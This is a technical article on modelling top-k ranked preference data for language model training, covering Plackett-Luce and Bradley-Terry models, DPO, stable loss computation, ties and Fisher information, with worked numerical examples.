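# Top-k ranked feedback in preference learning: modelling rankings as sequential choices and measuring what they add

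## What a top-k ranking records and how it is used in training

Top-k ranked feedback is preference data in which a judge looks at K options, called the candidate set, and lists the best k in order. The other options rank below these k but have no order among themselves. In language model training, the options are usually answers to one prompt, and the judge is a paid annotator or another AI model. For example, a judge who reads nine answers and reports a first, second and third choice has given a top-3 ranking with K = 9.

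Developers collect top-k rankings to train a model towards answers that people prefer, without having to define what makes an answer good. Most training methods take a simpler input, a pair of answers in which one was preferred to the other. A longer ranking is worth the judge's extra effort only if it adds enough information beyond such a pair and the training method can use that information.

### Four records of one judgment

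Suppose a judge reads answers A, B, C and D and prefers them in that order, from best to worst. The four answers make six pairs, and the common feedback formats differ in for how many of these they reveal the judge's preference.

| Format | What the judge reports | Comparisons it implies | Comparisons it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison (only A and B on show) | A | A over B | the other five |
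| Single-best label | A | A over B, C and D | B–C, B–D, C–D |
| Top-2 ranking | A, then B | A over B, C and D; B over C and D | C–D |
| Full ranking | A, B, C, D | all six | none |

A single-best label is a top-k ranking with k = 1, and a pairwise comparison is a single-best label on two candidates. A top-3 ranking of four answers is a full ranking, because only one answer is left for last place. In general, a top-k ranking of K answers determines the order of k(2K − k − 1)/2 of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs. With nine answers, a single-best label determines the order of 8 of the 36 pairs, and a top-2 ranking determines 15.

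The count assumes that a judge places every unranked item below the ranked ones. *Bayesian Plackett-Luce Mixture Models for Partially Ranked Data* (Mollica and Tardella, 2015) makes the same assumption. The assumption suits a judge who read every answer and ranked only the top two, but it is wrong for one who never read answer D. The method in *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items* (Allison and Christakis, 1994) easily handles survey respondents who rank four of six items and leave the rest blank. It needs a more general formula when a respondent ties two items for third place and then ranks a fourth and a fifth.

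None of the four formats records how much better one answer is than another. A judge who finds A slightly better than B gives the same ranking as one who finds A far better. Information about the size of the gap can come only from repeated judgments, through how often judges rank A above B.

### Utility, noise and the choice formulas

People do not always give the same answer to the same question. Echenique and Saito use the example of Alice, who likes wine better than beer. When offered both, she usually takes wine but occasionally takes beer. Judges also disagree with one another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

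The standard way to model this is to give each option a utility, a number that is higher for more preferred options, and to add noise. Allison and Christakis write the value that a respondent attaches to an option as a systematic part plus a random part:

$$U_i = u_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here u is the utility and ε is a fresh random draw for each option. The respondent picks whichever option has the highest total on that occasion, so an option with a lower utility wins whenever the draws favour it by enough. If the draws are independent and follow a particular bell-like but lopsided curve, the Gumbel or extreme-value distribution, then the difference between two of them follows the logistic distribution, and the probability of choosing A over B has a simple form:

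$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{u_A}}{e^{u_A} + e^{u_B}} = \sigma(u_A - u_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula. With K options on show, the same assumptions give the probability that option i comes first:

$$P(i \text{ first}) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{u_j}}$$

Machine learning researchers call this the softmax, and economists call it the multinomial logit. The Gumbel distribution is used partly for convenience. Normally distributed noise is just as natural, but Allison and Christakis note that it is more cumbersome to compute and typically gives very similar results.

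The calculations are easier with an option's weight, which is the exponential of its utility. If A, B, C and D have weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, their utilities are 2.08, 1.39, 0.69 and 0, with a constant gap of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). Shown only A and B, a judge picks A with probability 8/(8 + 4), or two thirds. Shown all four, the judge picks A with probability 8/15, about 53%, and D with probability 1/15. A is clearly the best answer, but the judge still picks another one nearly half the time. Only the ratios between weights affect these probabilities, so multiplying all four weights by ten would change none of them. D's utility of zero is therefore a convention and does not mean that D is worthless.

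The odds between A and B are two to one in both cases, because adding C and D reduced the probabilities of A and B in equal proportion. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. It follows from the softmax formula, as *Survey Statistics* (2026) points out for voters choosing between a left-wing candidate, a right-wing candidate and another candidate. It is also a strong assumption about how people choose. Allison and Christakis concede that it is easy to invent cases where the assumption is implausible, but defend the model as a reasonable approximation. They add that the assumption is no less plausible for rankings than for single choices, and that violations are easier to detect with rankings because each respondent gives more information.

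The rest of the Alice example shows a second limitation of the softmax. Alice sometimes picks beer over wine and sometimes soda over beer, but never soda over wine. Because an exponential is always positive, the softmax gives every available option some chance of being chosen. It can make the probability that Alice picks soda over wine very small, but not zero.

### Origins in psychology and economics

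The psychologist R. Duncan Luce put forward the independence property as an axiom of choice in 1959, and the statistician Robin Plackett published his analysis of permutations in 1975. Mollica and Tardella credit both with the Plackett-Luce model of rankings, also called the sequential choice model. In this model, a judge picks an option as the best with probability proportional to its weight, sets it aside, and picks again from those that remain. To get from choices to rankings, Luce also assumed that people build a ranking by repeatedly choosing the best of the remaining options. Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen state in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking* that the choice axiom and this assumption together imply a distribution in the Plackett-Luce family.

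Economists derived the same model from random utility. Daniel McFadden developed the logit model for single choices in 1974, and in 1981 Beggs, Cardell and Hausman extended it to rankings to study the potential demand for electric cars. Few people had bought one, so purchase records were of little use, and the researchers asked people to rank descriptions of hypothetical vehicles. Marketing researchers arrived at the model independently around the same time and named it the exploded logit because it breaks one ranking into several choices. The manual for *cmrologit*, a command in the statistics package Stata, lists these names as synonyms. Allison and Christakis later brought the method to sociology with a survey that asked 475 physicians which kinds of life support they would be likely to withdraw.

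Rankings appealed to researchers in all these fields because the additional ranks should make estimates more precise, and a survey that already shows each respondent five options can collect them at little extra cost. The marketing researchers also found early on that estimated utilities often changed with the number of ranks used. If the model is right, they should differ only by chance.

### Reward models, policies and DPO

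A survey about cars has a fixed list of options, and an analyst can estimate one utility for each. Language models write new text every time, so a list of utilities for past answers would be of no use with the next one. Developers instead train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, which plays the part of the utility. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs by removing the final layer of a language model and training what was left to output one score. For a prompt x with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley-Terry probability:

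$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The loss is small when the network scores the winner well above the loser and large when it has them the wrong way round.

The policy is the model that developers want to improve. It assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards answers with high scores. A penalty, weighted by a setting β, keeps the policy close to a reference model, which is usually the policy as it was before this stage. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards kinds of text that were absent from the reward model's training data and that the reward model scores inaccurately.

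Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to the penalised problem. For any reward r, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the policy:

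$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is the rescaling factor. It is a sum over every possible answer, far too many to compute, but it is the same for all answers to one prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels, just as a constant added to every utility would. What remains is the first term on the right, the scaled log-ratio. This is the implicit reward, written $\hat r$ below, and DPO computes it from the policy in training. Put in the place of the reward model's score, it turns the earlier loss into a loss on the policy itself:

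$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_w) - \hat r(x, y_l)\big)$$

An answer's implicit reward is positive if the policy is more likely to write it than the reference model is, and negative if the policy is less likely to. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss on any pair is log 2, about 0.69. Each training step raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, and gives more weight to pairs that the implicit rewards rank in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

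When β is small, the penalty is weak and a modest preference among judges can move the policy a long way. In the running example, judges prefer A to B two times out of three, so over many such judgments the loss is lowest when A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 0.69. To reach that gap with β = 0.1, the ratio of A's probability to B's must be 1,024 (2^10) times what it was under the reference model. With β = 1, the ratio only has to double.

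DPO became popular because it is simple. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as easier to implement and more stable to train than RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues derived a version of DPO for full rankings in an appendix, but their main text and experiments use pairs.

### Why rankings end up as pairs

Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine answers per prompt to speed up the work, then turned each ranking into all its pairs. Nine answers give 36 pairs. An annotator who judged those pairs one by one would see each answer eight times, for a total of 72 readings instead of the nine needed for a ranking. Pairs are convenient for training because the standard losses take only a winner and a loser.

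Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, describe a reduction common in academic work that discards more of the ranking. Researchers generate several answers, score them with an existing reward model, and keep only the highest and the lowest. In the four-answer example, this keeps only A over D, which is the least uncertain of the six comparisons. The method also requires knowing which answer came last, so it cannot be applied to a top-2 ranking.

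Splitting a ranking into all its pairs, which the literature calls rank-breaking, keeps every comparison the judge made but loses how they are connected. With four answers, the top-2 ranking "A, then B" becomes five pairs. Under the sequential choice model, the judge made two choices, A from the four answers and then B from the remaining three, but a loss that adds up the five pairs treats them as five separate judgments. Tang and Feng argue that such conversions risk distorting the preferences and discarding information, and they propose training on the ranking directly. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) also argues for this and extends ranked training to penalties other than the one in DPO.

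The case against splitting rankings into pairs is weaker in practice than in theory. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which deals with learning rewards from the rankings of vision-language models, reports two relevant results by Lee, Yi and Oh. Under the sequential choice model, longer rankings can in theory make learning more sample-efficient. But when the same researchers compared that model with pairwise splitting on identical rankings, splitting could take less computation and also perform better.

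## Computing the probability of a top-k ranking

Under the sequential choice model, the probability of a top-k ranking is a product of k fractions, one for each stage. The numerator is the weight of the option that the judge picked at that stage. The denominator is the total weight of everything the judge had not yet picked, including the options that stay unranked. If options 1 to k are the ranked ones in order, and options k + 1 to K are the unranked ones in any order, the formula is:

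$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{w_j}{\sum_{l=j}^{K} w_l}, \qquad w_i = e^{u_i}$$

Suppose again that answers A, B, C and D have weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, which add up to 15.

| Reported ranking | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8/15 | 0.533 |
| A, B | 8/15 × 4/7 | 0.305 |
| A, B, C | 8/15 × 4/7 × 2/3 | 0.203 |
| B, A | 4/15 × 8/11 | 0.194 |

Once A is removed, the other three answers have a total weight of 7, so B comes second with probability 4/7. A fourth stage would not change the ranking's probability, because D is the only answer left and is chosen with probability 1. The order A, B, C, D is the most probable full ranking, yet only about one judge in five reports it. Longer rankings are more specific and so less probable, which means that a lower likelihood on top-3 data than on top-1 data does not indicate a worse fit.

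The ranking "A, B" is only 1.57 times as probable as "B, A", although A has twice B's weight. Both probabilities have 8 × 4 in the numerator and 15 as the first denominator. The second denominator is the total weight of the remaining items, which is 7 if A is chosen first and 11 if B is.

### From Gumbel noise to a sequence of choices

Suppose one judge sorts all the options once by their noisy values, U = u + ε, and another picks them in stages. If the noise is independent and Gumbel-distributed, any given ranking is equally likely under both procedures. Mollica and Tardella cite a 1977 paper by Yellott for this result.

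The proof is short if we replace each value U by T = exp(−U), which turns the highest value into the smallest. A Gumbel variable falls below z with probability exp(−e^(−z)), and therefore:

$$P(T_i > t) = P(\varepsilon_i < -\log t - u_i) = \exp(-e^{u_i} t) = e^{-w_i t}$$

This is the exponential distribution with rate w. Each option behaves like an alarm clock that rings at a random time, and clocks with larger weights tend to ring earlier. The ranking is the order in which the clocks ring. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, call this the exponential-race representation. To find the probability that clock i rings first, multiply the density of its ringing at time t by the chance that all the others are still silent, and add up over t:

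$$\int_0^\infty w_i e^{-w_i t} \prod_{j \neq i} e^{-w_j t}\, dt = \int_0^\infty w_i e^{-t \sum_j w_j}\, dt = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

This is the first fraction in the product. The second follows because exponential clocks are memoryless, meaning that if a clock has not rung by time t, its remaining waiting time has the same distribution as its original waiting time. After the first ring, the remaining clocks therefore start a new race with the same rates, and the same integral gives the second fraction, then the third.

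The race also explains why analysts can fit ranking models with software for survival analysis, the study of times until an event, such as patients' survival times. Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling rankings in R*, note that Allison and Christakis fitted their ranking model with the Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool of that field.

Researchers can simulate rankings, for instance to test an estimation method, by adding Gumbel noise to the utilities and sorting the totals from highest to lowest. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2026) describe this method in *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank*. If v is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, then −log(−log v) is a Gumbel draw. For items A, B, C and D, the uniform numbers 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6 give noise of 0.37, 1.50, −0.48 and 0.67. Adding this to the utilities 2.08, 1.39, 0.69 and 0 gives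 totals of 2.45, 2.89, 0.22 and 0.67. The simulated ranking is B, A, D, C, and a top-2 record of it is "B, A".

### Other noise distributions

The general random utility model allows any noise distribution. Tang and Feng write the probability of a top-k ranking as an integral over all the noise terms at once, which in the present notation is:

$$P(1 \succ \dots \succ k) = \int \mathbf{1}\Big\{U_1 > U_2 > \dots > U_k > \max_{i > k} U_i\Big\}\, f(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

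Here f is the joint density of the noise. The indicator in bold is 1 when the noise puts the options in the reported order, with every unranked option below the k-th, and 0 otherwise. The integral is the share of noise draws that would produce the observed ranking.

With normal noise, the model is the probit, and the integral has no closed form once there are three or more options. For a first choice with independent noise of unit variance, it reduces to

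$$P(i \text{ first}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi(z) \prod_{j \neq i} \Phi(z + u_i - u_j)\, dz$$

where φ is the normal density and Φ the probability of falling below a given value. In the Gumbel case, the corresponding product collapsed into one exponential, because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. Φ is itself an integral with no elementary formula, and a product of several Φs does not simplify.

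Under normal noise, the winning option's value affects the chances for second place, because every other option must lie below it. Second place therefore can't be treated as a fresh choice among the remaining options. The calculation has to carry the winner's value forward, so a top-k ranking requires k nested integrals. Analysts solve these numerically or by simulation, which is slow inside a training loop that evaluates millions of rankings. Some models outside the random utility family have closed-form top-k probabilities, such as the Mallows-RMJ model, which uses only the order of the options.

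### Unranked options and smaller candidate sets

A judge who reports only "A, B" has some opinion about C and D, but the model gives "A, B" the same probability whether we ignore that opinion or sum over both possible orders of C and D. The full ranking A, B, C, D has probability 0.203 and A, B, D, C has 0.102, which add up to the 0.305 in the table. Zhu and colleagues prove the general case by factoring the probability of each full ranking into one term for the reported prefix and one for the tail. The tail is a complete ranking of the leftover options under the same model, so its probabilities over all possible orders add up to one, leaving only the prefix term. With nine answers and a top-3 ranking, this avoids summing over the 720 orders of the other six.

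The model is also consistent across candidate sets. If we take rankings of all K options and look only at the relative order of some subset, that order follows the same formula, using only the subset's weights. *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) calls this property internal consistency. It holds in the race because removing a clock does not change when the others ring. For example, with B, C and D on show, B finishes above C in three orders: B, C, D (0.381), B, D, C (0.190) and D, B, C (0.095). These probabilities add up to two thirds, the same as the Bradley-Terry probability 4/(4 + 2).

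Because of this property, a developer can pool rankings of four answers with rankings of nine, or with plain pairs, and fit one set of utilities to all of them. The property also shows where pair-splitting goes wrong. Each pair on its own has the correct Bradley-Terry probability, but multiplying the probabilities of the five pairs in "A, B" gives 0.253 instead of 0.305. For full rankings, Han and Xu prove that estimates from split pairs still converge on the true utilities as data accumulate, provided the comparisons connect the options well enough.

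### The loss and how to compute it

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the joint ranking likelihood, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \left[ \log \sum_{l=j}^{K} e^{u_l} - u_j \right]$$

For "A, B" the two terms are log(15/8) = 0.629 and log(7/4) = 0.560, for a loss of 1.188.

Code that follows the formula literally can fail. In 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential of any number above about 88 is too large to store, and in 16-bit half precision the limit is about 11. Programmers avoid the problem by keeping everything in logarithms and accumulating the sums from the bottom of the ranking upwards:

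1. Put the utilities in the reported order, with the unranked options last.
2. Compute L, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the unranked options.
3. Go from place k up to place 1. At each place, replace L by log(e^L + e^u), where u is the utility of the option in that place, then add L − u to the loss.

In step 3, the code takes the larger of L and u and adds log(1 + e^(−d)), where d = |L − u|. The only exponential is then at most 1 and cannot overflow. Step 2 also prevents overflow, by subtracting the largest utility before exponentiating and adding it back afterwards. In the example, L starts at log 3 = 1.099, rises to log 7 = 1.946 after adding B, and reaches log 15 = 2.708 after adding A. Each option enters the calculation once, so the running time after sorting grows in proportion to K.

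Summing the weights from the bottom of the ranking avoids a rounding error that can occur when each denominator is computed by subtraction. Mollica and Tardella write the denominator as the total weight minus the weights of the options already chosen, which is mathematically equivalent. But suppose the first-ranked option has a utility of 20 and the other two have weights 2 and 1. The first weight is about 485 million, and 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are spaced 32 apart, so adding 3 changes nothing. Subtracting the first weight then leaves a second-stage denominator of 0 instead of 3. Summing from the bottom gives the correct denominator because it computes the 3 before adding the large weight.

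Oosterhuis and colleagues found a related problem in PL-Rank, a fast algorithm for computing the gradients of such ranking models. PL-Rank normalises its running sums only at the last step, so they can become extremely large or small before then, causing a severe loss of precision. In the researchers' experiments, PL-Rank became unstable over long training runs, while their own estimators, which compute gradients by standard automatic differentiation, remained stable.

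For small fixed lists of options, speed depends heavily on the software. Turner and colleagues fitted the model to 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi with several R packages. The fastest took 0.1 seconds and the slowest 84, and one package failed to finish.

### The gradient

The gradient shows how one ranking moves the utilities. At each stage, the push on an available option is 1 if the judge picked it and 0 otherwise, minus the probability that the model gave it at that stage. An option that has already left receives no further push. For the ranking "A, B":

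| Answer | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − 0.533 = +0.467 | – | +0.467 |
| B | 0 − 0.267 = −0.267 | 1 − 0.571 = +0.429 | +0.162 |
| C | 0 − 0.133 = −0.133 | 0 − 0.286 = −0.286 | −0.419 |
| D | 0 − 0.067 = −0.067 | 0 − 0.143 = −0.143 | −0.210 |

B loses the first stage but wins the second, so its net change is a small increase. C falls twice as far as D because, at each stage, the model had given C twice D's chance of being picked. A single-best label would provide only the changes in the stage 1 column, where B falls along with C and D.

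The pushes in each column add up to zero, and they are small when the judge picks what the model already expected. The utilities that best fit a whole dataset are those at which each option's pushes cancel across the dataset. Han and Xu express this as a matching condition that each option must appear in the ranked places as many times as the model predicts, where each prediction takes into account the picks before it.

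### Convexity and what the data can identify

Each stage contributes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials minus a single utility. The subtracted utility is linear, so all the curvature comes from the log-sum-exp. If p is the vector of choice probabilities at a stage and we move the utilities in some direction v, the second derivative of the loss is

$$\sum_i p_i v_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i v_i\Big)^2$$

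This is the variance of v when we draw options with probabilities p, and a variance is never negative. The loss at each stage is therefore convex, and so is the total loss, which means that any local minimum is also a global minimum. (The curvature of the total loss, averaged over possible rankings, is the Fisher information.) El Mesaoudi-Paul, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Online Preselection with Context Information under the Plackett-Luce Model*, credit Schäfer and Hüllermeier with a proof for utilities that are linear functions of an option's features. The guarantee does not extend to neural reward models, whose loss is convex in the rewards but not in the network's parameters.

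The variance is zero when v is the same for every available option, so rankings, like single choices, identify only differences between utilities. Adding the same constant to every utility leaves the ranking probabilities unchanged, and software packages fix that constant in different ways. Han and Xu make the utilities add up to zero, which turns those of A, B, C and D into 1.04, 0.35, −0.35 and −1.04. The PlackettLuce package by Turner and colleagues makes the weights add up to one, so each weight is the option's probability of coming first among all of them. In language model training, each prompt has its own free constant because judges only compare answers to the same prompt, so a reward of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another does not mean the first answer is better.

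A convex loss may still have no minimum at finite utilities. If an option wins every comparison, raising its utility always lowers the loss, so its estimate grows without limit. Turner and colleagues give the condition that rules this out, which is that there must be a chain of wins from every option to every other. Data from the 2002 season of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, fail this condition because four drivers finished last in every race they entered. An earlier analysis by Hunter dropped them. The PlackettLuce package keeps such options by adding fictitious wins and losses against an imaginary competitor, which pulls all the estimates slightly closer together.

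If one judge ranks a set of answers only once, the set cannot meet the condition, because its top answer never loses to another answer. Reward models still give finite scores because one network scores the answers to every prompt and developers stop training after a limited number of steps.

### Leaving unranked options out of the denominator

A common coding error is to sum only over the options that appear in the ranking. For "A, B" the fractions then become 8/12 and 4/4, and their product is 0.667 instead of 0.305. This is the probability that A beats B when they are the only options. It leaves out the information that both beat C and D, so the loss has no gradient for the utilities of C and D. With a single-best label, the only fraction is 8/8, so the loss is zero for any utilities and training has no effect.

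The error also distorts the comparison between the ranked answers, making them look more alike than they are. Among judges whose top two are A and B, the order "A, B" is 1.57 times as common as "B, A", so the faulty formula would give odds of 1.57 to one when the true odds are two to one. Among the few judges whose top two are C and D, the order "C, D" is only 1.08 times as common as "D, C", though the true odds are again two to one.

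The mistake is easy to make with existing software. Turner and colleagues distinguish top-n rankings, in which the missing items rank below all the listed ones, from subset rankings, in which the missing items were not compared. Only the denominators of a top-n ranking should include the missing items. Most of the packages they reviewed supported only one of the two kinds. Their own package handled subset rankings, and its input format uses a zero to mark an item outside the comparison. A user who enters zeros for C and D therefore gets the faulty formula without warning.

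### Unordered top-k sets

In some interfaces, the judge ticks the best two answers without ordering them. If a program stores the ticks as "A, B" because A came first on the page, and applies the ranking formula, it trains on a preference for A over B that the judge never expressed. The correct probability is the sum of the probabilities of both orders, 0.305 + 0.194 = 0.499.

In general, the sum has k! terms. Ten ticked options have more than 3.6 million orders. Zhu and colleagues use the exponential race to shorten the calculation. The event is that every ticked clock rings before the first unticked one, and expanding its probability gives a sum over the subsets S of the ticked set:

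$$P(\text{ticked set}) = \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S|} \frac{b}{b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i}$$

Here b is the total weight of the unticked options. For A and B, with b = 3, the sum is 1 − 3/11 − 3/7 + 3/15 = 0.499, as before. The number of terms is now 2^k, or 1,024 for ten ticks, which is still a lot to compute inside a training loop.

Their proposal, Mult-DPO, replaces the exact probability with one that is easy to compute. Imagine k independent draws from all K options, each with probability proportional to weight and with every drawn option put back. The replacement is the probability that the draws hit each ticked option exactly once:

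$$k! \prod_{i \text{ ticked}} \frac{w_i}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} w_l}$$

This approximation is never larger than the exact probability, because putting options back keeps the denominators at their full size. Its negative logarithm is therefore an upper bound on the exact loss, and minimising it limits the exact loss too. For A and B the approximation gives 0.284, and the exact value is 1.75 times as large. Zhu and colleagues prove that this ratio cannot exceed (1 + a/b)^(k−1), where a is the total weight of the ticked options and b is the total weight of the unticked ones. In the example the limit is 5. If the unticked options had a total weight of 12 instead of 3, the ratio would be 1.35 and the limit 2. The approximation works best when the unticked options are strong, and it is exact when only one option is ticked.

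Zhu and colleagues tested the method on recommender systems, where a user likes several items without ranking them. For training examples with at most three liked items, they could compute the exact loss, and the substitute loss stayed above it as predicted. They also compared the substitute with a loss that sums over all pairs of a liked and a rejected item. With a model of half a billion parameters, the ranking score rose from 0.086 to 0.095 for book recommendations, but only from 0.062 to 0.065 for films. The standard errors were between 0.002 and 0.0035, so the difference for films may be due to chance.

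### Ties

A tie can mean two things, and each leads to a different likelihood. One is that the judge has a preference that the record does not show, for instance because a rating scale is too coarse. One of the strict orders that fit the record is then the true one, so the probability of the tied ranking is the sum of their probabilities. The R package ROlogit treats ties this way. If a judge puts A first, B and C level and D last, the sum is 0.203 for A, B, C, D plus 0.122 for A, C, B, D, or 0.325. Working group by group gives the same result, multiplying the 8/15 probability that A is chosen first by the probability that B and C both beat D, in either order.

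The tie may instead be a real outcome, as a draw is in football. Turner and colleagues model this by letting the judge pick either one option or a tied group at each stage. Each possible pick S receives a strength

$$f(S) = \delta_{|S|} \Big(\prod_{i \in S} w_i\Big)^{1/|S|}$$

and its probability is f(S) divided by the sum of f over all the picks then available. For a single option, δ is 1 and f is just its weight. For a pair, f is the geometric mean of the two weights times δ₂, a parameter that sets how common ties are. Two equal options on their own tie with probability δ₂/(2 + δ₂).

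Turner and colleagues fit the model to a 1970 chocolate pudding dataset, in which people tasted two of six brands and could declare a tie. Of the 57 comparisons between the first two brands, 16 were ties. The estimate of δ₂ is 0.75, which means two equally good puddings tie about 27% of the time.

With the same δ₂, a judge who sees only A and B picks A with probability 0.49, picks B with probability 0.25 and declares a tie with probability 0.26. The odds of A against B are still two to one. Breaking each tie at random lowers the apparent odds to 1.65, while always choosing A because it is listed first in the file raises them to 3.06. Discarding the ties keeps the odds right but loses information, because ties are more frequent between close options. A and D, with weights 8 and 1, would tie only 19% of the time.

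### Picking the worst option first

Some judges work from the bottom, rejecting the worst answer and then the worst of the rest. It is tempting to assume that the same formula covers them. The natural counterpart for such a judge makes each rejection proportional to 1/w, so that options with low weights leave early. With B, C and D on show and weights of 4, 2 and 1, the two models differ:

| Order, best to worst | Picking the best first | Rejecting the worst first |
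|---|---|---|
| B, C, D | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| B, D, C | 0.190 | 0.229 |
| C, B, D | 0.229 | 0.190 |
| C, D, B | 0.057 | 0.095 |
| D, B, C | 0.095 | 0.057 |
| D, C, B | 0.048 | 0.048 |

The best-first calculation gives the order C, B, D a probability of 2/7 × 4/5 = 0.229. The worst-first calculation uses the inverse weights of B, C and D, which are 1/4, 1/2 and 1. D is removed first with probability 1/1.75 and B next with probability 0.25/0.75, so the same order has a probability of 0.190.

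The difference arises because the Gumbel distribution has a long tail on the high side, so an option occasionally gets a very high value but rarely a very low one. Under best-first picking, the weakest option, D, therefore comes first 14% of the time, while the strongest, B, comes last only 10% of the time. Rejecting the worst first amounts to flipping the noise, so D comes first 10% of the time and B comes last 14% of the time. With only two options, the shape does not matter because the difference between two Gumbel draws is symmetric, and B beats C two times out of three in both columns. Rankings of three or more options are therefore needed to tell whether the judges picked the best first or rejected the worst first.

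## How much information each extra rank adds

A judge who ranks the best two of four answers gives more information than one who marks only the best, but how much more depends on the measure. One measure is the number of different labels the judge could have given. Another is Fisher information, which is more useful for estimating the utilities because it describes how precisely a label determines them.

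### Counting the possible labels

A top-k ranking of K options has K!/(K − k)! possible outcomes. For four answers, there are 4 single-best labels, 12 top-2 rankings and 24 full rankings. The most information a label can carry, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of its number of possible outcomes. These three labels can therefore carry up to 2, 3.6 and 4.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for a pairwise comparison. A label reaches its limit only if all outcomes are equally likely. In the running example, where answers A, B, C and D have weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, a first choice carries 1.64 bits instead of 2 because A wins more than half the time.

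Much of the information this measure counts is noise. If 1,000 answers are equally good, a single-best label carries about ten bits, but those bits only identify the answer with the highest random draw. Such a label is less useful for estimating the utilities than two pairwise comparisons.

### Fisher information as a sum over stages

Fisher information is the average curvature of the loss, so more information means a sharper minimum, which the data locate more precisely. It also equals the covariance matrix of the pushes that make up the gradient, which average zero at the true utilities. For one stage with choice probabilities p, the matrix is

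$$I_{\text{stage}} = \operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}$$

The diagonal entry for an option is p_i(1 − p_i), and the entry for two different options is −p_i p_j. Whatever the judge picked earlier, the pushes at the next stage still average zero, so pushes from different stages are uncorrelated and their covariances add up:

$$I_{\text{top-}k} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{diag}(p^{(j)}) - p^{(j)} p^{(j)\top}\right]$$

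Here p^(j) is the vector of choice probabilities at stage j, with zeros for options already picked, and the expectation is over the judge's possible earlier picks.

The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, reduces the matrix to one number. For a single stage it is 1 − Σp_i², the probability that two judges given the same options would pick different ones. A stage at which all judges agree adds nothing to the trace.

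### Four equally good answers

If m options are left and all have the same utility, each has probability 1/m and the stage adds 1 − 1/m. For four equally good answers, the labels compare as follows:

| Label | Trace | Worth in independent pairs | Pairs it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Single-best label | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Top-2 ranking | 3/4 + 2/3 = 1.42 | 2.8 | 5 |
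| Full ranking | 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2 = 1.92 | 3.8 | 6 |

The conversion into pairs assumes that the comparisons are spread evenly over the six possible pairs. By symmetry, 100 full rankings then give as precise an estimate of each utility difference as 383 independent comparisons.

A full ranking of four answers gives less information than six independent pairwise comparisons because the comparisons it implies overlap. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, whereas a separate judge asked about A and C could have disagreed. Treating the six pairs as independent therefore makes standard errors at least 20% too small. A full ranking of nine answers implies 36 pairs but gives only as much information as 12.3 independent ones, so the same mistake makes standard errors at least 41% too small.

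The trace can also be compared for a fixed amount of reading. When a judge reads four answers, marking the best gives 0.75, judging them as two separate pairs gives a total of 1.0, and ranking the top two gives 1.42.

When there are more options to rank, the first few ranks each add almost the same amount of information. For nine equally good answers, the first three stages add 0.89, 0.88 and 0.86. These figures assume that the judge picks the third answer as carefully as the first, and they would be lower if the lower ranks were noisier.

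The same quantity appears in a limit on how well any unbiased method can estimate the utilities. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, study many users who each rank a few items from a large collection. If N users each rank K of n items, their Cramér-Rao bound implies

$$\max_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat u - u\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{(n-1)^2}{N\,(K - H_K)}, \qquad H_K = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K$$

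The left side is the expected sum of squared errors for the least favourable utilities in the allowed range. At equal utilities, the trace for a full ranking is the sum of 1 − 1/m for m from 1 to K, which equals K − H_K. For four items, this error is at least 0.047 with 100 full rankings and at least 0.18 with 100 pairwise comparisons.

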